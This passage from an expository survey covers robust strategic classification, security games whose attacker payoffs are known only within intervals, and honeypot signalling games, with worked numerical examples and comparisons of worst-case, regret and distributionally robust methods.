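If only attackers change their data, the loss on honest users does not depend on *k*, and the loss on attackers rises with *k*. The problem is then convex without the penalty, and the lowest costs are the most damaging for every classifier. Training against those costs alone gives exactly the worst-case solution, so the learner needs to know only the lower limits of the set.

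This shortcut requires one attacker that is the worst against every classifier. The two-message game has no such attacker, because type A gains more than type B if the defender flags nothing, but less if the defender flags 60% of blatant messages.

### Convergence

At each step, the basic algorithm finds the most damaging cost for the current classifier, then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the penalised loss under that cost. After *T* steps, the worst-case loss on the training data is within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible value, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. With Euclidean distances, the number of features doesn't appear directly in the constant. Limited training data add a further error that shrinks as 1/√n, where *n* is the number of training examples.

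For data sets too large to process in full at every step, a second algorithm samples small batches of data. It spaces a finite list of costs between the two extremes and gives each a probability. In every round, it raises the probabilities of costs with high losses, then adjusts the classifier to reduce the average loss under the new probabilities. It converges at the same rate as the first algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor. Since the loss is largest at an extreme, listing only the two extreme costs would be enough.

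### The least favourable prior

The probabilities in the batch algorithm are a prior chosen to be as bad as possible for the learner. An average over costs can't exceed the largest loss, and a prior that puts all its probability on the worst cost equals it, so guarding against every cost in a set is the same as guarding against every prior on it. If ℓ is continuous and convex in *w*, and the permitted classifiers form a compact convex set, the minimax theorem gives

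min over *w* of max over *c* of ℓ(w, c) = max over priors *p* of min over *w* of Σ p(c) ℓ(w, c).

The prior that attains the maximum on the right is called the least favourable prior. It makes the lowest achievable average loss as high as possible. The worst-case classifier is a Bayesian solution for this prior. In the one-feature game, the loss is convex for weights between 0 and 1, and the least favourable prior puts all its probability on *c* = 4.

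In the two-message game, if the defender flags 40% of blatant messages, both attacker types gain 6 and the defender's payoff is −0.708 against either. No other strategy guarantees as much. The least favourable prior gives type A a probability of 27%, the point at which the Bayesian defender switches from flagging nothing to flagging 60% of blatant messages. At that prior, every rate between 0 and 60% gives the defender the same average payoff, but only 40% guarantees −0.708, so a defender that knows the prior can still choose a filter with a poor worst case.

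Without convexity, the link can fail. In the lender example, qualified applicants have scores of 0.03 and unqualified ones −0.03. If half are qualified, and applicants can raise their scores by 0.9 in one case and 1 in the other, no single threshold works in both cases and the worst-case error is 50%. But for any prior over the two cases, the better of the thresholds 0.9 and 1 has an average error of at most 25%. A lender who tosses a coin to choose between these thresholds and publishes the result has an average error of 25% in either case. Randomising removes the difference between the worst-case and Bayesian errors because the average loss is linear in the probabilities.

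### The price of a wider set

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise making the set broad enough to contain the true cost but no broader. Their guarantee holds even if the cost changes over time, as long as it stays in the set. They conjecture, but do not prove, that under suitable conditions performance declines gradually if the cost leaves the set.

In the previous section's example of two normally distributed groups, a lender who knew how far applicants can move would misclassify 2.3% of them. If the lender knows only an interval that contains this distance, it minimizes its worst-case error rate by preparing for the midpoint. That worst-case rate rises with the interval's width, from 3.7% at one standard deviation to 8% at two and 25% at four. A narrower interval can do just as badly if it excludes the true distance. If the lender allows for moves of 1 to 3 standard deviations but applicants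 can move 4, the error rate is also 25%.

Small errors in the cost do the most harm on features that the attacker can change easily, so the learner gains most from narrowing the intervals for those features.

The usual objection to worst-case training is that it gives up performance against likely attackers to protect against unlikely ones. In the one-feature game, the worst-case leader lowers its largest loss by 0.065 but raises its average loss by 0.071. Its weight of 0.45 does better than 0.76 only if more than about 76% of the data come from the attacker with *c* = 4. A learner with even a rough idea of the frequencies would often prefer 0.76. A weight of 0.45 is easier to justify when one large loss would be ruinous, or when the learner can't correct its choice later.

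### A neighbourhood of priors

A learner can start from its best estimate of the prior and guard against every prior within a given distance of it, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) extends this approach to games. The result is a Bayesian game if the set of priors considered contains only one, and Aghassi and Bertsimas's game, which uses no prior, if it contains every prior on an uncertainty set.

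The table applies this to the one-feature game when the learner commits first. The starting prior is 50/50, and the radius is the total variation distance used in the regret bound. The attacker with *c* = 4 is the more harmful type, so with a radius of 0.1 the learner prepares for a 60% share of that type instead of 50%.

| Radius | Weight | Average loss if the 50/50 prior is right | Loss if *c* = 4 |
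|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | **0.383** | 0.650 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.385 | 0.632 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.401 | 0.604 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.454 | **0.585** |

The first bit of caution is almost free. A radius of 0.1 adds 0.002 to the average loss and takes 0.018 off the worst loss. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 0.053 and takes off only 0.019. (Minimising the largest regret also gives a weight of about 0.70 here, without any prior.)

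Data can help set the radius. If half of 100 identified cases come from one type, the true share is within 10 percentage points of that about 95% of the time, which suggests a radius of 0.1. However, the neighbourhood only allows for different probabilities of the types on the list, so it doesn't protect against a type the learner left out.

*Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) offers a similar adjustment for uncertainty about opponents' behaviour. Players know the game but worry that opponents may depart from equilibrium because they have limited computation, have the wrong objective or act irrationally. A penalty lets each player choose a level of caution between equilibrium play and fully guarding against the worst case.

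### Sets that depend on earlier decisions

So far the uncertainty set has been fixed. In the two-stage model by Alhanouti and colleagues, it depends on the first classifier, *w*, and the learner solves

minimise over *w*: R₀(w) + max over ω in Ω(w) of [min over *w′* of R_ω(w′)].

R₀ is the first year's strategic hinge loss under known costs, and R_ω is the second year's loss under the costs that ω produces. The learner chooses the second classifier, *w′*, after seeing the new costs, so only the first choice has to allow for the worst case. Ω(w) is the set of non-negative ω that satisfy Fω ≤ h + Gw, where *h* gives baseline limits and the matrices *F* and *G* describe how the classifier shifts them. In the main experiment, the second-year cost of changing feature *i* is *sᵢ*/ωᵢ², so a larger ωᵢ lowers the cost of manipulation.

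This problem is hard to solve exactly. Alhanouti and colleagues replace the dual norm with a simpler upper bound and relax the remaining products of variables into linear constraints. On average, their method took 12 seconds instead of the 4.9 hours needed for an exhaustive search, but the resulting loss was 24.5% above the optimum.

The test used simulated college applicants with two features, SAT scores and extracurricular activities. The table gives averages per 100 applicants for a learner that anticipates its effect on costs and one that ignores this effect.

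| | Year 1, anticipates | Year 1, ignores | Year 2, anticipates | Year 2, ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 26.8 | **25.9** | **7.4** | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate | 23.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate | 13.4 | 24.6 | 2.3 | 16.5 |

Over both years, the learner that anticipated its effect made 34.2 errors instead of 49.7. In the first year, more applicants manipulated under its classifier, but most of them were qualified. In the second year, hardly anyone manipulated because manipulating had become more expensive.

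The gain depends on how the experiment links weights to costs. More weight on a feature can make it easier to manipulate a year later, so the learner benefits from lower weights. The opposite happened when colleges dropped their admission tests, since test preparation became cheaper. Halving every weight, including any constant term, changes no admission decision, but in this model it shrinks the set of future costs. The learner can therefore also make future manipulation appear harder just by rescaling the weights, unless it fixes their scale.

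### Actions the learner has never thought of

A learner who uses an uncertainty set for costs must still know which actions people can take. Tang, Ho and Liu drop that requirement in *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* (2021). Their example is a teacher who grades students on an exam and homework. The teacher knows that students can study or copy homework, but students might also hire a tutor or do something else the teacher hasn't considered. The teacher wants the grading rule with the best worst-case result over all possible sets of additional actions.

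Known actions limit how bad the result can be. Suppose studying gives a student a mark of 80 and takes effort worth 10 points, and the final score equals the mark. Studying is worth 70 points to the student. The student will choose an unknown action only if it is worth at least as much, and since effort can't be negative, the expected mark must be at least 70. Tang and colleagues use this argument to replace the unknown actions with a condition on the expected score. They conclude that, under mild conditions, some linear rule is at least as good in the worst case as any other rule.

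This result can fail when the grading scale has limits. Suppose marks run from 0 to 100 and the final score can't exceed 100. A rule that awards 1.25 points per mark, up to 100 points, makes studying worth 90, which guarantees an expected mark of 72. No linear rule within the same limits guarantees more than 70. To match 72, a linear rule would have to award 125 points for a perfect mark.

The model also fits teachers better than spam filters. Its rule gives a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no decision, and the decision maker's benefit depends only on the features after the change. This second assumption is reasonable if a higher mark reflects real learning, but an email provider gains nothing when a spammer makes a message look more legitimate.

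## Protecting targets when attacker payoffs are known only within intervals

A security game is a leader–follower game in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets, such as airport terminals or computer servers, and an attacker strikes one of them. The defender's strategy is a coverage probability for each target, and with *m* identical guards these probabilities add up to *m*. The attacker sees them before striking. With ten guards and 100 targets, the defender chooses 100 coverage probabilities instead of a probability for each of the about 17 trillion ways to place the guards. Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the Coast Guard have used such games.

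The defender usually knows what it would lose at each target, but has to guess what the attacker would gain. As Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) point out in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, it may be clear that terrorists prefer some targets to others, but not exactly how much they value a successful attack. An expert may be willing to give a range for that value, but not probabilities within it.

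### How a small error becomes a large loss

Suppose one guard protects two targets. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, the attacker gains 5, and the defender loses 10 if it is target 1 and 2 if it is target 2. If the target is guarded, neither player gains or loses anything.

If the defender guards target 1 with probability *x*, the attacker expects 5(1 − *x*) from target 1 and 5*x* from target 2. The defender wants the attack to fall on target 2, where it loses only 2*x*, so it raises *x* to 1/2, the point at which both targets are equally attractive to the attacker. The defender then loses 1 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes.

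If target 1 is really worth 6 to the attacker, the attacker expects 3 from striking it and 2.5 from striking target 2. So the attacker strikes target 1, and the defender loses 5. The table shows the loss for other levels of coverage.

| Probability of guarding target 1 | Loss if target 1 is worth 4 | Loss if it is worth 5 | Loss if it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | **0.89** | 5.56 | 5.56 |
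| 1/2 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 5.00 |
| 6/11 | 1.09 | 1.09 | **1.09** |
| 5/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

With coverage of 6/11, the defender loses at most 1.09 for any value from 4 to 6. The last row is the minimax choice against an attacker who only wants to cause damage, and it is needlessly cautious if the interval is right.

A defender with a prior would nearly always choose 6/11 too. Suppose the value is either 4 or 6. Preparing for 4 reduces the loss by 0.20 if the value is 4 but increases it by 4.46 if the value is 6, so it is better only if the probability of 6 is below about 4%. In the regression game with one feature, by contrast, the worst-case weight was better than the Bayesian one only if more than about 76% of the data came from the harmful attacker. Caution is more worthwhile here because the attacker switches targets abruptly.

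Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this fragility is typical. They call a best commitment unstable if the attacker has another, equally good response that leaves the defender worse off. If both sides' payoffs come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique and is either deterministic and stable or random and unstable. The defender's loss from the other response is also rarely small. If the defender's payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is random and this loss is at most Δ is at most of order Δ/W.

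While the attacker's response stays the same, the defender's payoff is linear in the probabilities it commits to, so the defender gains by shifting them until the attacker is about to switch responses. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) makes the same point about attackers who have seen only a limited number of the defender's moves, and recommends a commitment slightly inside the region where the attacker responds as the defender wants.

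Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover security games with three or more targets. Their payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target is guarded, so the same numbers recur throughout the payoff table, and such repetition has probability zero under a continuous distribution. The same mechanism still applies to these games. It does not affect zero-sum games, because responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

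### Guarding against every payoff in the intervals

In the model of Kiekintveld and colleagues, the defender knows only the lowest and highest possible values of each of the attacker's payoffs. For any coverage, the attacker's expected payoff from target *i* therefore lies between lowᵢ and highᵢ. Let R be the largest of the lowᵢ. The attacker can get at least R from some target, so it might strike target *i* only if highᵢ ≥ R. The defender chooses the coverage that maximises its own expected payoff when the attacker strikes whichever of these possible targets is worst for the defender.

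This definition counts a target as possible even when it only ties with another. In the example, the defender must therefore guard target 1 slightly more than 6/11 of the time, but the defender no longer depends on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favor.

Which targets are possible depends on the coverage, so a linear program can't solve the problem directly. The algorithm instead searches for the best payoff D that the defender can guarantee. To test a given D, it does the following:

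1. It guesses which target sets R, and gives that target just enough coverage for the defender to get D if the attack falls there.
2. For every other target, it computes the coverage that would give the defender D there, and the coverage that would make the target unattractive even at the attacker's highest payoffs. It uses the smaller of the two.
3. It raises any coverage that is too low for the guess in step 1 to be correct.
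4. If the total is no more than the number of guards, the defender can guarantee D. Otherwise the algorithm tries the next guess.

In the example, let the defender try to keep its loss to 1.2. Guarding target 2 with probability 0.4 does this for an attack there, and leaves the attacker with 3. Keeping the loss at target 1 to 1.2 would take coverage of 0.88, but coverage of 0.5 is enough to make target 1 worth no more than 3. The total is 0.9, so one guard suffices. For a loss of 1, the same steps require 0.5 and 0.583, which is too much. Repeated halving of the range leads to 1.09. (The printed formulas for the coverage in step 2 give one minus the correct value, which is the probability of leaving the target unguarded.)

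The algorithm's running time is of order n² log(1/ε) for *n* targets and a tolerance of ε. In random games with guards for a fifth of the targets, it handled 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact mixed-integer program needed for 300. When the attacker's payoffs were the ones a standard solution would have assumed, the guarantee left the defender only slightly worse off than that solution would have.

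Kiekintveld and colleagues also used intervals as a shortcut when the defender does have a prior. They replaced each payoff's distribution with an interval around its mean, whose width was proportional to the standard deviation. In games with 15 targets and three guards, this shortcut gave the best results when the payoffs were uniformly distributed. With normal distributions, it did slightly worse than a method that samples thousands of attacker types, but it was much faster. Using only the mean of each payoff did badly throughout, as in the regression game.

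The comparison slightly favours the intervals, because the researchers tried eight widths for each setting and reported the best. A defender can choose a width this way only if it can simulate attackers from its prior.

The intervals also let each payoff vary independently of the others. If a change in the attacker's circumstances raised the value of all targets together, the algorithm would still prepare for one target at its highest value and the rest at their lowest. It may then assign coverage to guard against combinations that can't occur.

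### Minimising the largest regret

A worst-case defender can waste its protection on a target where protection hardly helps. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) show this in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* with one guard and three targets. The attacker gains between 0 and 10 from any unguarded target, and between −4 and 0 from any guarded one. The defender's payoffs are:

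| Target attacked | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

The intervals are so wide that an attack on target 1 is always possible. The worst-case defender therefore always guards target 1, which guarantees a payoff of at least −6. But if the attacker only wants target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5 by guarding target 2, so its regret is 11.

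Nguyen and colleagues choose the coverage that minimizes the defender's largest regret over all payoffs in the intervals. They report coverage of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, with a largest regret of 6.2. But with their published intervals, the largest regret of that coverage is about 7.9. Suppose the attacker gains 2.07 from target 1 if it is unguarded, loses 4 if it is guarded, and gains almost nothing from the other targets. The attacker then slightly prefers target 1, and the defender gets −6.66. A defender who knew these payoffs would guard target 1 a little more, put the rest of its coverage on target 2, and get about 1.24, which is about 7.9 more.

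The argument for minimizing the largest regret still stands, because coverage of about 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17 lowers that regret from 11 to 6.7 while reducing the defender's worst payoff from −6 to −6.56.

Finding such a coverage is hard because the intervals contain infinitely many possible payoffs, and each has its own best coverage to compare with. The algorithm, called MIRAGE, works with a growing list of scenarios:

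1. It starts from a random sample of attacker payoffs, each paired with an alternative coverage.
2. It finds the coverage with the smallest largest regret on the list. Since the list leaves scenarios out, this regret is a lower bound on the true answer.
3. It searches all the intervals for the scenario in which that coverage has the most regret, which gives an upper bound.
4. If the bounds differ, it adds the new scenario to the list and returns to step 2.

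In the two-target example, suppose the value of target 1 is either 4 or 6, and the algorithm starts with a list that contains only 4. The best coverage for this list is 4/9, which gives no regret if the value is 4. If the value is 6, the regret is 4.46, so the algorithm adds 6 to the list. The best coverage for both values is 6/11, with a regret of 0.20 if the value is 4. No other scenario has a higher regret, so the algorithm stops. The regret rule and the worst-case rule give the same coverage in this example.

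Step 3 is the difficult one because the attacker's payoffs multiply the alternative coverage and the problem is not convex. MIRAGE uses a local search that was about 100 times as fast as a standard nonlinear solver on games with 100 targets and found regrets within 1% of the solver's on average. But if the search misses the worst scenario, the upper bound is too low and the algorithm may stop too early.

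In tests with eight guards and intervals two points wide, MIRAGE took about ten minutes for 50 targets. With 20 targets, it came within 5% of the best regret after nine rounds. MIRAGE is far slower than the worst-case algorithm, which may be the only practical option for a defender with thousands of targets.

The defender can also use regret to decide which information would help most. Nguyen and colleagues let the defender ask an expert whether the attacker's payoffs at a target lie above or below the middle of their intervals. In the two-target example, the largest regret is 0.20 when the value of target 1 can be anything from 4 to 6. Learning that the value is at most 5 lowers the regret to 0.11, and learning that it is at least 5 lowers it to 0.09. In games with 20 targets, choosing each question by an optimistic estimate of how much the answer would reduce regret worked significantly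 better than asking about targets at random.

In *Making the most of our regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues worked with staff of the Uganda Wildlife Authority to apply the same approach to wildlife protection. Payoffs are easier to estimate for poaching than for terrorism, because frequent attacks provide data that counter-terrorism lacks.

### Attacks that take several steps

An intruder in a network or a guarded building makes a series of decisions and may learn new information between them. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) extended the interval model to such games in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*. The attacker's payoff at each possible ending of the game is known only within an interval. At every decision point, their mixed-integer program computes each action's value to the attacker under the highest and lowest payoffs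 in these intervals. The attacker might choose an action if its highest value exceeds the lowest value of every alternative, and the defender assumes the attacker will choose whichever of these actions harms the defender most.

The mixed-integer program's size grows with the game at the same rate as that of a program for known payoffs, but solving it can still take exponential time. In one test game, an intruder crosses a map towards one of three exits while two patrols try to catch it. For a version with about 194,000 positions, solving the program took 40 seconds with exact payoffs, up to 27 minutes with intervals of moderate width, and under seven minutes with the widest intervals.

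A smaller version of the game shows the benefit of using intervals. Kroer and colleagues computed the defender's strategy with intervals of various widths, then changed the values of the three exits and let the intruder respond. The table gives the defender's guaranteed payoff and its worst payoff over the changes they tried.

| Error the defender allowed for | Guaranteed payoff | Exit values off by up to 1 | Off by up to 2 | Off by up to 3 |
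|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.842** | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| ±0.5 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| ±1 | 0.688 | **0.688** | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| ±2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | **0.667** | **0.667** |
| ±20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The guarantee in the first row holds only if the defender's payoff estimates are exact. Allowing for errors of ±2 lowers the guaranteed payoff by 0.175 but protects against a drop of 0.368. In the third row, a defender who allowed for errors of only ±1 but faced an error of 2 got 0.417, less than one who had allowed for no error. Widening the interval does not always help, since allowing for errors of ±20 left the defender with only 0.500.

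### An uncertain prior over payoffs

A defender may have estimates of the probabilities but not fully trust them. *Computing the optimal distributionally-robust strategy to commit to* (Ananthanarayanan and Kroer, 2022) uses distributionally robust optimisation to choose the commitment that performs best under the worst prior in a set.

In the two-target example, suppose the defender believes that target 1 is worth 6 to the attacker with probability 2% and 4 otherwise. If it trusts this prior, it guards target 1 with probability 4/9 and expects to lose 0.98. If it allows for an error of two percentage points, the probability of 6 is 4% in the worst case, and guarding with probability 4/9 is still slightly better than 6/11. If it allows for three points, the probability of 6 may be 5%, and the defender switches to 6/11. Its guaranteed expected loss is then 1.09, which is 0.11 more than it would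 expect to lose with 4/9 if the original prior were correct.

The computation is at least as hard as with a single prior, which is the NP-hard problem that DOBSS addresses.

### Attackers who choose nearly optimal responses

An attacker may also misjudge the coverage, calculate badly, or settle for a target that is good enough. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) protects the defender against all three at once. It assumes that the attacker may choose any response whose expected payoff is less than δ below the attacker's maximum, and that it will choose the one worst for the defender.

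With δ = 0.5 in the two-target example, the defender needs 5(1 − x) to be at least 0.5 below 5x, which gives x = 0.55 and a loss of 1.10. The same coverage also protects the defender if target 1 is worth anything up to 6.11 to the attacker, although the method does not use intervals. The defender cannot distinguish an error in the assumed attacker payoffs from a mistake by the attacker, because both lead to a response that looks slightly wrong in the assumed game.

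How much payoff the defender gives up for this protection depends on how easily it can steer the attacker. The inducibility gap Δ is the largest margin such that, for every attacker response, some defender commitment makes that response better for the attacker than all others by at least Δ. Gan and colleagues prove that when all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, the defender gets at least its strong Stackelberg equilibrium payoff minus δ/Δ.

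The proof mixes two commitments. The defender plays its ordinary best commitment with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and with probability δ/Δ it plays one that makes the desired response better for the attacker than any other by Δ. The desired response is at least as good as the others under the first commitment, so under the mixture it is better by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ. The attacker's error is too small to overcome this margin and change its choice. Since no payoff is below zero, the defender loses at most a fraction δ/Δ of its original payoff.

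In the two-target example, Δ is 1 after scaling because guarding one target all the time makes the other better for the attacker by the full value of a hit. Scaling also reduces an error of 0.5 to 0.1. The bound therefore allows the loss to rise by 1 in the original units, but the actual rise is 0.1.

Gan and colleagues prove that finding a commitment within 1/(2n) of the best payoff is NP-hard, where *n* is the number of attacker responses. Their exact method goes through sets of possible responses, so its running time grows with 2ⁿ, about a million for 20 targets. Approximate solutions take less time, but still more than any polynomial in the size of the game. Gan and colleagues also construct a game in which both the standard and minimax commitments fall at least 0.25 short of the robust payoff, so neither is a safe substitute.

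Protection of this kind treats a tiny mistake the same as one just below δ. MATCH, a method De Nittis and Trovò describe in their survey, instead limits the defender's extra loss to β times what the attacker gives up by its mistake, so the limit is lower for smaller mistakes. With β = 5, the defender in the two-target example guards target 1 with probability 0.565. If the attacker strikes target 1 anyway, it gives up 0.65 and the defender loses another 3.2.

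Another option is to assign probabilities to the attacker's mistakes. In the quantal response model, which De Nittis and Trovò also describe, the attacker strikes a target with probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is its expected payoff there. A larger λ means fewer mistakes. With λ = 2, the best coverage of target 1 is about 0.66, and the expected loss is 1.40. Under this model, the defender's loss changes smoothly with its coverage, but the defender has to estimate λ from past attacks.

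### Not knowing the game and not knowing the outcome

All these methods are for a defender who does not fully know the game, either because the attacker's payoffs or their distribution are unclear or because the attacker may not choose the best response. Sinha separates this from uncertainty that remains even when both players know the game perfectly. For example, a poacher may know how often elephants visit each part of a park but not where they will be tonight.

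How a player values such a gamble depends on its attitude to risk. One of Sinha's measures replaces the expected reward with

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)],

where X is the random reward and a higher θ means more aversion to risk. With θ = 5, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth about 0.14 instead of 0.5.

Risk aversion is mathematically close to distributional robustness. The same value results if the player evaluates the reward under the worst possible probabilities, with a penalty that grows as those probabilities move away from the true ones. But a defender uses a set of priors because its information is poor, and better information shrinks that set, whereas more data on elephants would not make a poacher less averse to risk.

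Sinha tested the model on a game with two patrols and ten areas, built from 1,592 records of elephant locations in Lobéké National Park, Cameroon. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more areas, and the best defence concentrated on the areas that elephants visited most. Strategies trained on the earlier 70% of the records and tested on the rest did about as well as or better than a risk-neutral strategy. The gains were close to zero when a patrol could visit several areas, so flexible patrols already covered most of the risk.

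A defender who is unsure only about what the attacker wants can therefore use a prior, intervals, or a mixture of the two. Nguyen, in *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games*, says the choice generally depends on how much data is available.

### Worst case or regret

The regret rule counts a large loss that the defender could have prevented as a large regret, so it also responds to the usual argument for the worst-case rule, that some losses are too large to risk. It ignores only the part of a loss that no coverage could have avoided, such as most of the damage at target 1 in the three-target game. It is therefore the better rule when one target is bad for the defender whatever the defender does.

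The worst-case rule is better when the defender must stay above some fixed level, for example because it has promised someone that level. It is also much easier to compute and to check. The defender can verify a worst-case guarantee using only the highest and lowest value of each target to the attacker, whereas verifying a regret guarantee requires comparing the defender's coverage with the best alternative for every combination of payoffs. The published three-target example shows how easily a bad combination can be missed.

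The two rules often agree when the intervals are narrow, as in the two-target example. They differ most when it is hard to tell from the intervals which target the attacker prefers. In that case, asking an expert a few questions may help more than changing the decision rule.

### From targets to classifiers

A classifier that flags each message with some probability resembles a coverage plan that guards each target with some probability. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the defender caps an attacker's gain by flagging each message often enough. The interval algorithm does the same calculation to make a target unattractive, with R as the cap. A filter that knows only a range for the attacker's gain could therefore use the top of the range to set its flagging probabilities.

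However, a filter can flag any number of messages, though each false alarm adds to the defender's losses. Guards are limited in number, so protecting one target leaves less protection for the others. A comparison of false alarms and missed attacks would therefore have to replace the test of whether total coverage exceeds the number of guards. There are also so many messages that a single test would take about 275 billion steps in Roussillon and Loiseau's game with 19 features.

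Small payoff errors are also less likely to cause sudden losses when the attacker gains what the defender loses, as is roughly the case in fraud. If the fraudster switches to a payment that is slightly more profitable than the bank expected, the bank loses only slightly more. The risk is greater when the two sides value an attack differently, as they can with spam.

A security defender can also set the coverage of each target separately, within its budget. A learner that adjusts the weights of a linear model or a neural network changes its decisions on many messages at once, so it may be unable to make one attack less attractive without making another more attractive. The loop behind MIRAGE only alternates between finding the best classifier for a list of attackers and finding the attacker that causes that classifier the most regret, so it does not need separate control. But with a deep network,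 both steps are non-convex, so neither the lower nor the upper bound on the regret would be reliable.

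## Honeypots and the attacker's beliefs about the defender

A honeypot is a decoy machine that a defender places in a network to waste an attacker's effort or expose the attacker's methods. In the games so far, the attacker knew something that the learner or defender had to guess. Here, the defender knows which machines are decoys, and the attacker has only a prior belief about which ones are.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 from breaking into a real machine and loses 15 by attacking a honeypot, because the defender then sees the attacker's tools and can block further attacks. If the machines look alike and a share *h* of them are honeypots, an attack is worth 10(1 − h) − 15h on average. This is positive only when *h* is below 40%, so a defender with 60 real machines needs at least 41 honeypots to deter the attacker.

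### Signaling games

The defender can also try to influence the attacker's guess. Game theorists model this as a signaling game, in which a player with private information sends a message and another player acts on it. In the honeypot version:

- the type is whether a machine is real or a honeypot;
- the message is how the defender presents the machine, for example by simulating traffic and mouse movements so that a honeypot looks busy;
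- the belief is the probability of a honeypot that the attacker arrives at after seeing the message;
- the action is to attack or withdraw.

The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has three conditions. Each defender type must send its best message given how the attacker reacts. The attacker must choose its best action after each message given its belief. The belief must follow from the prior and the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule, except after messages the defender never sends, where any belief is allowed.

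In a separating equilibrium, real machines and honeypots send different messages, so the attacker learns which is which. In a pooling equilibrium, they send the same message, and the attacker's belief stays at the prior. Pawlick and Zhu (2015) prove in *Deception by Design* that the honeypot game has no separating equilibrium. If the defender labelled every machine truthfully, the attacker would attack the real ones and avoid the honeypots, so the defender would gain by swapping the labels.

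When fewer than 40% of machines are honeypots, there is a pooling equilibrium in which the defender presents every machine as real and the attacker attacks them all. The attacker must believe that any machine labelled a honeypot is still at least 60% likely to be real. Otherwise, the defender would relabel a real machine as a honeypot.

In Pawlick and Zhu's model, the defender gains 5 when the attacker hits a honeypot, gains 1 when the attacker leaves a real machine alone, and loses 10 when the attacker breaks into one. In the example, the defender's average payoff per machine jumps from −4 to 0.6 when the honeypot share passes 40%, because the attacker stops attacking. The attacker's payoff is close to zero just below and just above that point, so an attacker willing to give up very little to do harm could keep attacking. Having a few more honeypots than the minimum is therefore safer.

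### An attacker who can test machines

Honeypots often run on virtual machines, which take longer than physical ones to carry out certain processor instructions. An attacker can time those instructions and flag any machine that takes too long. A lower time limit catches more honeypots but also flags more real machines.

Suppose the attacker's test flags 80% of honeypots and 20% of real machines. Attacking unflagged machines is worthwhile if 10 × 0.8(1 − *h*) > 15 × 0.2*h*, so *h* must be below 8/11, or about 73%. Attacking flagged machines is worthwhile only if 10 × 0.2(1 − *h*) > 15 × 0.8*h*, so *h* must be below about 14%. To deter every attack, the defender with 60 real machines now needs about 160 honeypots instead of 40.

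However, the test does not always hurt the defender. The table gives the defender's average payoff per machine when it presents every machine as real.

| Share of honeypots | No test | Test with 20% errors | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −9.0 |
| 20% | −7.0 | **−6.0** | −8.0 |
| 30% | −5.5 | **−5.2** | −7.0 |
| 50% | **0.5** | −3.4 | −5.0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

When 20% of the machines are honeypots and the attacker has no test, it attacks every machine. With the test, it leaves flagged machines alone, including a fifth of the real ones. The defender observes fewer attacks on honeypots but gains more from the real machines that escape attack. This benefit comes entirely from the test's false alarms, and a perfect test would always leave the defender worse off than no test.

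Pawlick and Zhu studied a game in which the attacker gains 15 from attacking a real machine and loses 22 from attacking a honeypot. They gave the attacker a test that flagged 80% of the honeypots presented as real, but also half of the real machines. The test made both sides better off when roughly 30% to 40% of machines were honeypots. When 50% were honeypots, the attacker would have stayed away without the test, and the test lowered the defender's payoff from 0.5 to about −2.

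Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, extended the analysis and concluded that defenders should not always try to remove every sign of a decoy. At a honeypot share of 10%, the most accurate of three tests was best for the defender, because the attacker ignored a weaker test's warnings and attacked everything. But this advice suits only a defender with too few honeypots to deter attacks. In the example, a defender who can raise its honeypot share just above 40% gets a payoff of 0.6 if its decoys are undetectable, far more than it could gain from the test's mistakes.

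### Why the defender mixes truth and lies

A test can also remove the pure equilibria, in which neither side randomises. In the 2015 paper, pure equilibria existed when 10% or 80% of machines were honeypots. At 40%, they existed only if the test was useless or perfect.

Take the test that catches 80% of false presentations and raises a false alarm on 50% of true ones. Suppose the defender presents every machine as real, and the attacker attacks those that the test does not flag. A honeypot then has only a 20% chance of drawing an attack. If the defender presented it truthfully as a honeypot, the test would raise a false alarm half the time. An attacker who treats a flagged label as a lie would then attack, so telling the truth raises the chance to 50%. The defender therefore has a reason to abandon the plan. (If the attacker ignored the test after the new message, its response would be predictable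 and the defender could exploit that instead.)

Both sides then have to randomise. With a test that catches 90% of false presentations and has 30% false alarms, and a honeypot share of 28%, the defender presents about 47% of honeypots truthfully and disguises about 9% of real machines as honeypots. (These figures follow from the equations in the 2018 paper's proof. The formulas printed in its theorem give different ones.)

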